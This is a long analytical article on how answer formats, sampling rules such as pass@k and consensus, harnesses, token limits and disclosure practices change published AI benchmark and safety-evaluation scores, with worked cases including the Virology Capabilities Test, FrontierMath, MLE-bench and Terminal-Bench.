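In OpenAI's report, o1 and o3 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested that the newer model was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the format it recommends, where a model must select every correct option and no wrong ones.

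| Format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% |
| Identify all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached a ceiling, so the format could no longer distinguish the two models. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio's recommendation came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

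The harder format can also magnify a small improvement. Suppose each question has five options and the model judges each one independently. A model that judges 81% of options correctly will get all five right on about 35% of questions, and one that judges 85% correctly will do so on about 44%. A 4-point improvement per option would then be enough to explain o3's 9-point lead. The harder format can therefore show that o3 improved when the easier one could not, but the 9 points don't directly measure how much more it knew.

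The format also affects comparisons with people and across time. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 reports an expert average of 22.1% on this test, and Reed and colleagues note that the human scores come from the harder format. Comparing those scores with o3's 59% would greatly overstate the model's lead over experts.

Opus 5 also scored 59%, in July 2026. Anthropic appears to have used the harder format, since it compares the result with the expert score from that format. If so, a reader who compared the two 59% scores might wrongly conclude that models had not improved in 15 months.

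A test's name can prevent some of this confusion. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", so readers know the answer format before they see a score.

### Pass@12, pass@30 and consensus@32

A 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, lists sampling methods that companies reported for safety tests:

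| Developer | Type of test | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hacking challenges | pass@12 |
| OpenAI | Multiple-choice biology questions | consensus@32 |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | often pass@1 |
| Anthropic | Hacking challenges | pass@30 |
| Anthropic | Long-form virology tasks | pass@5 |

This is a secondary source, so anyone relying on these labels should check both the labels and the number of samples behind each estimate in the original cards.

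The pass@12 and pass@30 results for hacking challenges are not comparable. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, its pass@12 is 46% and its pass@30 is 79%. A developer's model could look much more dangerous simply because it had 18 more attempts.

Consensus@32 is a majority vote over 32 answers. As in the earlier example, the vote can be wrong on a question that the model answers correctly 30% of the time. In a safety test, this would hide that almost a third of users would get the right answer. Also reporting the single-attempt score would help reveal this.

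The comparison found no mention of tools or parallel attempts in safety tests by Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported safety tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. A later table by the Future of Life Institute shows that xAI had since published results of biology, chemistry and hacking tests for Grok 4. For Llama 4, the table includes Meta's statement that it had tested for help with weapons, but no description of the method. The table lists no biology or hacking tests for DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max or GLM-4.6 from Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu AI. The companies may have run tests that they did not publish.

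### A 2026 card against criterion 3.iii

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 came out almost a year after STREAM. The table below applies STREAM's criterion 3.iii to three of the card's tests. The marks are one reader's assessment, not Anthropic's or the STREAM team's. They are based on each test's own section and, for the biology tests, the card's general account of its chemical and biological evaluations. STREAM also credits details given elsewhere in the same document, so a mark of "not found" does not mean the card fails the criterion.

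In the RNA design test, a model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, but McCaslin and colleagues expect extending it to fields such as cybersecurity to be fairly simple, so the table includes ExploitBench.

| Item in criterion 3.iii | RNA design | Virology Capabilities Test | ExploitBench |
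|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Brief description | Left to earlier cards | Brief description |
| Sampling strategy | 8 attempts | Not found | 5 attempts in each of two conditions |
| Tools | GPU and scientific Python libraries | Not found | Not listed |
| Scaffolding | Not found | Not found | The benchmark's own harness, with longer timeouts |
| Prompt examples or design process | Not found | Left to earlier cards | Not found |
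| Limits | 2 hours of tool use, 1 million tokens | Not found | 300 turns, 12 hours |
| Sampling settings | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Anthropic gives the resource limits for RNA design and ExploitBench. STREAM requires these limits only for full credit, but each description lacks an item that STREAM requires at minimum. The missing items may be easy to supply. For the RNA test, Anthropic would only need to add a sentence naming the scaffold.

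The card gives much less detail about the virology test. Anthropic says that earlier cards describe the test and that it has changed the implementation only for compatibility with its tools and infrastructure. Referring to earlier cards is reasonable for a test that reappears in every card, but it would not satisfy STREAM, which counts only what is in the document being assessed. Readers who look up the earlier description also have to trust that the compatibility changes did not affect the score.

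Anthropic discloses more about alternative conditions. It tested the models on RNA design a second time with eight earlier reports and their scores to learn from, 24 hours of tool use and 2 million tokens. Because it added the reports and the larger budget at the same time, their effects cannot be separated. In the second condition on ExploitBench, Anthropic sent the model a message to keep trying whenever it stopped early. This raised Opus 5's average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 steps measured, which suggests that stopping early had lowered its score only slightly.

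The card also partly covers the rubric item on the highest score. Anthropic ran the chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of the model, including a version without its harmlessness safeguards, and reports the highest score across the snapshots for each test. Choosing the best variant inflates a commercial score, but here it makes the risk assessment more cautious. Readers would still need the number of snapshots to estimate how much of a high score was luck.

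That could matter when a score is close to a threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long-form virology tasks as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of the two. The section gives no standard error for that score, and one more run might have lowered it below 0.80. The score made little difference here because Anthropic already treated the model as having reached CB-1.

### What the law requires

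According to its system card, Anthropic's compliance framework covers the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The Code is a voluntary way to show that they comply. In its safety and security chapter, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating a model, such as adjusting its computing budget, scaffolding, tools and prompts. The elicitation must at least match the setting in which people are expected to use the model and, where misuse is part of the risk, what realistic attackers could do.

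Under the Code, companies describe their evaluations in a report to the EU's AI Office, but they do not have to publish these details. They must publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken their safeguards.

Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no standard for elicitation and does not specifically require developers to disclose prompts, token limits or numbers of attempts. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted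 version for five years.

A developer could therefore comply with both sets of rules without telling the public how many attempts it used to get a score. If it tested a model too weakly, it might be breaking its commitments under the Code, but outside researchers would be unlikely to notice from the published summary.

### Secrecy and attestation

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A biology question with its answer might help someone build a weapon, and publishing a whole test would let the answers leak into training data. Reed and colleagues add that elicitation methods could help attackers or be commercially valuable.

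Most of the missing settings are not sensitive in this way. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a score is an average of five attempts with a limit of 1 million tokens. The case for secrecy is stronger for prompts and specialised tools that make a model much better at a dangerous task, and for techniques that get round safeguards. Developers can still publish part of a sensitive item. McCaslin and colleagues recommend publishing an example question with the dangerous details blacked out, which still gives readers an idea of its difficulty.

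For details that must stay private, STREAM proposes attestation, in which the developer shows them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that organisation in the system card. Reed and colleagues counted a withheld item as disclosed if the report included such a statement. They suggest that the outside organisation check whether the elicitation followed best practice and say so publicly.

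An outside expert who attests to a test after reading the transcripts can catch problems that the published description doesn't show, such as a broken tool that kept causing the model to fail. But with only an attestation, other researchers cannot repeat the test or compare its score with another developer's, and they have to trust the expert's competence and independence. Staufer and colleagues reviewed evaluation reports and found that developers and evaluators rarely disclose how evaluators were chosen and paid.

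An attestation's value also depends on what it covers. A statement that an institute "reviewed the evaluation" could mean only that its staff read a summary. The institute could give more useful detail without revealing a dangerous method. It could report what material its reviewers saw, how long they had, how many setups the developer tried, and whether any of them produced a more worrying score than the published one.

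Companies also set their own rules for what to withhold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses risks across its models, lists "redaction scope and transparency" among the recent changes to its safety policy. Only someone who has seen the full text, such as an outside reviewer, can judge whether the company applied its rules consistently.

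## What benchmark papers disclose

Papers that introduce a benchmark often leave out settings needed to reproduce the original scores, even though the researchers usually publish the tasks and the code. These researchers want other people to run their test, and they have less reason for secrecy than a company testing its own model for dangerous capabilities.

### An audit of twelve papers

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) begin *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that used different harnesses and gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After spending an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which score to cite.

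They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers. Eight introduce agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task in several steps, often with tools. The other four introduce older static benchmarks, such as HumanEval, in which it answers a question or writes a short program. One auditor read each paper and its code repository and scored five fields as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed):

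- Benchmark identity: the version, the set of tasks and the grader.
- Harness: the scaffold, prompt, tools, stopping rule and software environment.
- Inference settings: the model, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the date.
- Cost: tokens, tool calls, time or money.
- Failures: how often each kind of failure occurred.

| Field | Eight agent papers | Four static papers |
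|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The agent papers have a much lower average than the static papers, but they scored slightly better on inference settings, the field that covers sampling. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls the agent average down, since the static papers have no such field. Their own scores do not support this, because the agent average would fall from 0.38 to 0.36 without the harness field.

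Part of the gap comes from uneven scoring of cost. The paper on MBPP, a static programming benchmark, received full marks because it reports training compute and carbon emissions. The SWE-bench paper also reports training compute but received a zero because it gives no cost for running the test. A zero for MBPP would lower the static average from 0.66 to 0.59.

### How the auditor scored SWE-bench

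The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, the joint lowest. It reports using greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, and generating one patch per task, so its benchmark results involve no selection among several answers.

The auditor scored the paper's disclosure of inference settings at 0.5. The paper leaves out the temperature, the top-p and top-k settings, the random seed, the software that ran the open model, and the date of the test. With greedy decoding, top-p and top-k have no effect and the seed has hardly any. The date matters more, because a provider can change the model behind a name without notice.

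The written scoring rules give full credit to a paper that names its sampling method and its number of attempts. The SWE-bench paper names both but did not receive full credit. It omits the seed, the software and the date, as does the paper on AgentBench, a collection of eight agent environments. The AgentBench paper still received full credit. The finding that only two of the twelve papers fully disclose their inference settings therefore depends on how strictly the auditor applied the rules.

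On the other four fields, the SWE-bench paper scored as follows:

- Benchmark identity, 0.5. The paper gives the number of tasks and says where to find them, but it does not identify a version of the data or the grader.
- Harness, 0. The researchers prompted the models directly, without an agent loop. Marking the field "not applicable" would have raised the paper's average to 0.25.
- Cost, 0. The paper says that training one model took 20 hours on four GPUs, but gives no tokens, time or money for the test itself.
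- Failures, 0. It describes typical mistakes without counting them.

### What the audit can support

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their audit a pilot. One person scored each paper once, and they expect that a second scorer might change two or three marks. Three half-point changes would move the agent average by less than 0.04, which would not close the gap between the two groups. The selection of papers is a bigger limitation, because they are well known rather than randomly sampled, and the newest dates from October 2024.

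The audit's five fields also don't cover how many attempts the evaluators reran or discarded, how many prompts they tried, or which tasks they used for tuning, all of which affect a score. A paper could earn full marks without reporting any of them.

Every zero reflected missing information, and the auditor found no false statements in the twelve papers, so a low mark does not mean that the experiment was poor.

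### Checking the MLE-bench paper

MLE-bench discloses the cost of running the models in some form, although the audit says that none of the eight agent papers does. The auditor had not read the full MLE-bench and OSWorld papers because the web versions failed to load properly, and used the abstracts and code repositories instead.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tests whether agents can do machine learning engineering, using 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. An agent receives the data, trains a model and submits its predictions. The headline score is the share of attempts that would have earned at least a bronze medal against the human entrants.

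MLE-bench reports that most setups made three attempts at each competition. OpenAI's o1-preview made 16 and GPT-4o made 36 when run in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle competitions. Each attempt could last up to 24 hours on a machine with one GPU, but AIDE stopped earlier if it had produced 500 candidate solutions.

| Model in AIDE | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 16.9% | 34.1% (pass@8) |
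| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 17.0% (pass@6) |

GPT-4o with six attempts matches o1-preview with one. Anyone who copied the two scores without the number of attempts would conclude that the models were equally good.

Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 hours per competition and up to 5,000 candidate solutions, which raised its score to 11.8%. Every hour they graded the solution AIDE ranked highest. The number of medals sometimes fell, because AIDE can replace a medal-winning solution with a worse one.

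The paper reports that o1-preview used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15.0 million output tokens per run through all 75 competitions. That is about 1.9 million tokens per competition, or 2.3 billion over the 16 runs. A full run takes up to 1,800 hours of GPU time.

The audit's rules accept token counts, a dollar price or running time as disclosure of cost, so the claim that no agent paper discloses inference cost is wrong. Full marks for cost would raise MLE-bench's score from 0.30 to 0.50, but the agent average only from 0.38 to 0.40. OSWorld's zero also needs to be checked against these rules. AgentBench, one of the six papers the auditor did read, at least gives numbers of model calls, about 4,000 and 13,000.

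Chan and colleagues also disclose some tuning. To improve performance, they modified all three harnesses they tested, and they describe the changes in an appendix. In one harness, the agent kept opening files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window. They also provide seven extra competitions so that other developers can tune agents without using the scored tasks.

MLE-bench asks developers to report the model, harness, internet access, hardware, running time, any competition solutions in the prompt, and other significant departures from the original setup. The list omits the number of attempts, although the paper's own results show that eight attempts can double a score.

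### Signs of change in 2026

*Agent in a Bottle* and *LongHorizon-Harness*, both from 2026, state their budgets precisely. Two papers are too few to show how common such reporting has become, and most of the sources McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize publishes a scoring formula, the harness code, the reasoning effort and the cost of a test, and its policy is to make a single run. On an informal reading, these disclosures cover many of the audit's questions about inference settings and cost. But they are spread over a paper, a testing policy, a code repository and results pages that ARC Prize updates as new models appear. An audit of the paper alone would miss some of them, and a reader who wants to understand a score has to find the version of each document that applied at the time.

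Publishing code helps, but it does not record what the researchers ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks, found that 83% of 24 runnable systems had public code, but only 38% had public versions of the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. These are agent systems, not benchmarks, but a benchmark's code can have the same problem. A configuration file may set one attempt as the default even if the published score came from five.

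### Academic studies that use existing benchmarks and tasks

Many published scores come from researchers who test a model on a medical exam, a legal question or a programming task without introducing a new benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 such evaluations from medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and other fields. The figures here come from the September 2026 revision of their audit, which they first posted in May.

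The researchers searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They used a DeepSeek language model to identify qualifying papers from their titles and abstracts and to extract details of the evaluations. They also used it to analyse the full text of 4,766 papers, and human coders checked a sample of its judgements. The table shows how many of those 4,766 papers stated each setting.

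| Setting | Share of papers that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off, for models with that option | 21.2% |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models able to use them | 5.6% |
| All the settings that applied | 1.2% |

If a paper doesn't mention tools, readers can't tell whether the model used any, because many products can search the web or run code without being asked.

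The share of papers that stated every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The full-text papers are an uneven sample, because they had to be freely accessible and half of them are medical.

Reporting standards may be higher in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers from top journals, in which 51% gave the date of the test, compared with 28% of medical papers and 5% of coding papers in their own sample. In the audit, 49% of papers gave the exact prompt and only 15% addressed the randomness of the model's answers.

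### How far the tested models lag

Academic studies also tend to test models that are no longer the best available. To measure the lag, Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model tested from the score of the best public model on the date of the evaluation.

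The median gap was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points with each year of publication. In papers from early 2026, the strongest model tested was most often GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because most papers do not give a test date. Where the date was missing, the researchers assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. For the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median is 3.52. Those papers may differ from the rest in other ways, but the result suggests the headline figure could be too high.

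Many papers add to the uncertainty by saying only that they tested "ChatGPT". The main analysis treats this as a version of GPT-3.5 from 2023. Treating it instead as different models depending on the date lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01.

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how weak elicitation can add to the lag by reducing a SWE-bench Verified score of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades, such as removing reasoning or tools. Only three of the downgrades come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and each of those also changes the model. The result therefore illustrates how losses can multiply, but it is a poor estimate of what elicitation alone contributes.

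The studies' conclusions may still be correct for the models they tested, but readers can go wrong by applying them to other models. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw a conclusion about AI or language models in general, not just the model tested. If a study finds that GPT-4o mini without tools fails at diagnosis, the headline "AI fails at diagnosis" leaves out both the model and the setup.

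Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the authors claim to have measured, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that most papers could cover these in about two sentences. They also want journals to require the information and funders to pay for access to current models.

### EvalCards

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary that developers would publish with a model. It reviews 68 papers on evaluation reporting and groups the problems into three types: missing details prevent others from repeating a test, results are hard to find and understand, and outsiders have no clear way to challenge a claim.

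The card lists the languages and types of input tested and has a row for each benchmark's metric and score. Separate columns hold scores from zero-shot prompting (no worked examples in the prompt) and from other prompting methods. The card also has space for safety tests, outside risk assessments and footnotes.

Dhar and colleagues filled in cards for three models from public documents. They could complete most of the capability section for OLMo 2, an open model, though they often had to look up the metric in other papers. They found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 but could not determine the metric or the prompting method for any of them.

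They entered all 13 of those scores under "alternative prompting" because they did not know whether the prompts were zero-shot, which makes an unknown setting look like a known one. A separate column for unknown prompting would prevent the mistake.

The card has no columns for the number of attempts, the selector, the token limit or the reasoning effort. A developer could write "pass@10" as the metric or explain the setup in a footnote, but the format does not prompt for these details. Dhar and colleagues leave compute cost to future versions, and they have not yet tested whether the cards help readers.

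### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a different project with a similar name. They built a website that assembles records automatically instead of asking developers to fill in another form. It combines a community database of results, information about models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model extracts from papers and repositories.

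Each score has a path that identifies the exact test. For example, the path for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH leads to the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. The site also flags missing settings, incomplete benchmark descriptions, scores that only the developer has reported, and disagreements between sources.

Reuel and colleagues applied this system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked each combination of model, benchmark and metric for the sampling temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the task. At least one required item was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. None of the agent results had a recorded plan or task limit.

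In 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator reported a score, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

These percentages describe the database, not everything developers have published. If a system card gives a token limit in an appendix but the database contains only the score, the limit counts as missing. A result of exactly 0.0% for developers suggests that some settings may have been lost this way. Temperature is also a poor test of disclosure for reasoning models that do not let the caller set it.

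The median benchmark had information for 3 of the 28 desired fields (10.7%). But the website had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark was probably one without a description there, even if its authors had documented it well.

Independent checks are rare in the database, where 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Some of these differences may be noise on small benchmarks, because the threshold doesn't account for chance.

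### What the proposed records would capture

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose a third kind of record, a small file that the harness writes automatically at the end of each run. They supply code for two open-source harnesses and suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the file with every submitted score. Automatic recording helps because researchers can forget a setting by the time they write the paper.

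The table compares their template with the sample EvalCard and with the settings that Evaluation Cards requires in its reproducibility check.

| Information | Automatic run file | EvalCard | Evaluation Cards check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | Yes | No column | Not required |
| Temperature | Yes | No column | Required |
| Token or step limits | Yes | No column | Required |
| Reasoning effort | No field | No column | Not required |
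| Harness | Name and version | No column | Required for agents |
| Prompt | A code that identifies the exact text | Zero-shot or other | Not required |
| Reruns and discarded attempts | No field | No column | Not required |
| Tasks used for tuning | No field | No column | Not required |

A score from the best of 100 answers could pass the Evaluation Cards check if its record included the temperature and token limit. The run file would be more informative because it includes the number of attempts, but the template has no field for the rule that combines those attempts into a score, even though stating that rule is one of the audit's criteria.

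Even a complete file describes only one run, so readers cannot tell from it whether the evaluator published the best of several. They would need a list of every run, or a plan published in advance that set the number of runs. Evaluation Cards has a field for linking to such a plan, but it is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

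## Comparing scores reported under different conditions

Suppose model X has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, while model Y always solves the same 60 and never solves the other 40. Which model scores higher depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows and which ones count:

| Metric | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 60% | Y by 10 points |
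| pass@2 | 75% | 60% | X by 15 points |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 60% | X by 40 points |
| pass^2 | 25% | 60% | Y by 35 points |

Every new attempt gives X another chance at the problems it missed, while Y repeats its mistakes.

Suppose model X scores 50% with one attempt and 75% with two, while model Y scores 60% with one. X's developer publishes 75% without mentioning the second attempt, and Y's developer publishes 60% for a single attempt. Both numbers are accurate, but a reader who compares them will think that X leads by 15 points, even though Y leads by 10 points when each model gets one attempt.

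### A procedure for two published scores

A reader can check most comparisons in five steps:

1. Identify the claim. The comparison may be about which model does better in the same setup, which product does more for its users, or whether a model could do something dangerous. Two products can each keep their own harness, but a comparison of models needs a shared one.
2. Line up the settings. These are the benchmark version and tasks, the attempts and the rule for counting them, the limits, the reasoning effort, the harness and tools, the treatment of errors and refusals, and the evaluator and date.
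3. Mark every missing setting as unknown, after checking the footnotes, code and changelog. A report that doesn't mention retries may have allowed none or many.
4. Ask which way each unknown could push each score, and by how much. An unknown threatens a lead only if it could have raised the leader's score or lowered the other one.
5. Accept, bound or reject the comparison. Accept it if the remaining unknowns are too small to close the gap or could only have narrowed it. Bound it if the reader can calculate a limit, such as "a lead of at least 5 points". Reject it if the unknowns could plausibly account for the whole gap. Both scores may still be correct for their own setups.

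Some bounds need only a little arithmetic. If a report gives pass@k but not pass@1, and the attempts were independent, then

1 − (1 − pass@k)^(1/k) ≤ pass@1 ≤ pass@k.

X's pass@2 of 75% means its pass@1 is between 50% and 75%. Pass@1 is at the lower limit if the model has the same chance of solving every problem, and at the upper limit if it always solves some problems and never solves the rest. Y's pass@1 of 60% falls inside this range, so either model could be ahead at one attempt. If Y had scored 45%, X would certainly lead.

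The range of pass@1 scores consistent with a given pass@k score widens quickly as k grows. The MLE-bench paper reports a pass@8 of 34.1% for o1-preview, which by itself would put the model's pass@1 anywhere between 5% and 34%. The paper reports a pass@1 of 16.9%.

A gap between two scores can also be due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a score of 87% from another model is weak evidence that the other model is better.

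A difference between two scores can be statistically significant even when their confidence intervals overlap. With 1,000 questions each, the intervals for scores of 83% and 87% would overlap slightly, but the difference would be 2.5 times its standard error. Readers should therefore calculate the uncertainty of the difference itself where they can.

### Two Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores

Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports a score of 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. The table compares the disclosures in the card with those for the leaderboard figures that the card cites.

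| Setting | Fable 5.1, system card | GPT-5.6 Sol, leaderboard | Possible effect on the 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | 15, averaged | Probably 5, averaged | Noise only |
| Reasoning effort | Max | Max | Either way, because developers define their settings differently |
| Harness | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Either way, size unknown |
| Time limits | Values not given | Unknown | Either way |
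| Safeguard refusals | Share not given | Unknown | Refusals by Fable 5.1 probably reduce the lead |
| Crashes and reruns | Unknown | Unknown | Either way |
| Evaluator | Anthropic | Leaderboard operator | Probably small |

Some evidence supports the last row. The two evaluators' scores differed by at most 2.5 points on the two older Claude models they both tested, and most of the lead would remain after a difference of that size.

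Chance is also unlikely to explain the lead. If the leaderboard made five independent attempts at each of the 66 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3 points. A generous allowance for the choice of tasks would raise it to about 6 points, and the lead would still be three times the standard error.

The harness is the main uncertainty, and its importance depends on the claim:

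- "Fable 5.1 in Claude Code completes more of these tasks than Sol in Codex CLI." A reader can accept this.
- "Fable 5.1 is the stronger model on this kind of work." This is likely but less certain. Fable 5.1 also beat Sol when Cursor ran both in one harness and when Proximal did, though on different tasks.
- "Fable 5.1 is 18.5 points better as a model." A reader should reject this, because nobody has measured how much of the lead comes from the harnesses.

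The leaderboard's operator could largely settle the last claim by running each model in both harnesses. Someone interested in what the weights can do should also start from the 60.9% that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored with fewer safeguards.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores of 38.3% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5 came from different harnesses and different sets of games, so comparing them does not even show which model is ahead.

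### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over two scores for one model concerns OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 with a score of just over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, Epoch AI put models such as GPT-4 and Gemini below 2%. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* notes that OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from comparing OpenAI's higher figure with a result obtained under more ordinary conditions. OpenAI's Mark Chen had attributed the higher figure to "aggressive test-time compute", but without a token limit or a number of samples, readers could not tell how much compute that meant.

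OpenAI and Epoch AI offered several explanations for the gap, and more than one may be right.

Compute has the most direct support, from Chen's remark and from the lower score that OpenAI published at the same time.

The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version for speed, cost and real-world use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. ARC Prize found the released o3 weaker than the preview on its puzzles.

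The difference in problem sets is a weaker explanation. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290. If the 290 included all 180, a score of 25% on the earlier set would mean 45 solved problems, or 15.5% of the larger set even if o3 had failed every added problem. Epoch AI reported 10%, or about 29 problems, so under this assumption the different problem sets cannot explain the whole gap. The calculation would be less reliable if Epoch AI had rewritten or removed some of the 180.

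Epoch AI also suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold. A similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, makes this more plausible. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's claim of over 32% for that model with Epoch AI's 11%, both at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's figure was for the first attempt, so repeated sampling is an unlikely cause of the gap. OpenAI also prompted the model to use a Python tool. That prompt, the scaffold, the compute per attempt and the problem set all remain possible causes. Epoch AI said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

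OpenAI's relationship with the benchmark added to the suspicion. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and could see the statements and solutions of all but a 50-question holdout set. This is a reason for caution when comparing o3 with other companies' models, but it explains little of the gap between 25% and 10%, because any advantage from seeing the questions would probably have raised o3's score in both tests.

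The two figures are poor evidence of how much weaker the released model was, because the compute, the model and possibly the problems and the scaffold all differed. The claim that o3 was ahead of earlier models is better supported. A score of 10% was still about five times the 2% that Epoch AI had given as the upper limit for those models, although the lead was much smaller than it had appeared in December.

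### How an evaluator's own settings change

Epoch AI's 10% for o3 also depended on the test setup. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* documents a limit of 1 million tokens per problem, and the software makes the model submit an answer once it has used 660,000. Epoch AI had raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because more and more models were running out of tokens, which implies an earlier limit of about 100,000. If that earlier limit applied in April 2025, o3 might have solved more problems with a higher limit.

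Epoch AI changed FrontierMath's version number when it raised the budget, and reran a selection of recent, high-performing models. Older models that it did not rerun still have scores from the smaller budget. Epoch AI has since corrected the problem set and now uses 338 problems, so readers have to check that two scores come from the same version before comparing them.

A reader can use the same notes to calculate how much technical failures could affect scores. On the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, xAI's Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem. Eight of its attempts hit errors, which the software generally marked as wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, or nine problems. Another three were marked as wrong because every retry had failed.

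Grok 4 solved one of the 40 uninterrupted problems, so solving all eight interrupted ones would only have tied it with Gemini 3 Pro's nine. Given that record, even a tie is very unlikely. But Epoch AI tested Grok 4 in July 2025, before raising the token budget, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro after the change. Readers cannot put a similar bound on the effect of the budget.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

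Testing models under the same setup removes many of these unknowns. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a paper from the ICLR machine learning conference, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They ran agents on tasks 21,730 times, for a total of about $40,000.

The paper introduces software that runs any agent on any of its nine benchmarks, spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call with its cost. Previously, only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the paper's models in the same scaffold. For the other seven, a reader who wanted to compare the models had to combine scores from different setups.

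The common infrastructure records cost as well as accuracy, which reveals differences that accuracy alone would hide. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, GPT-5 cost $171 in a scaffold called SeeAct and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in one called Browser-Use, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

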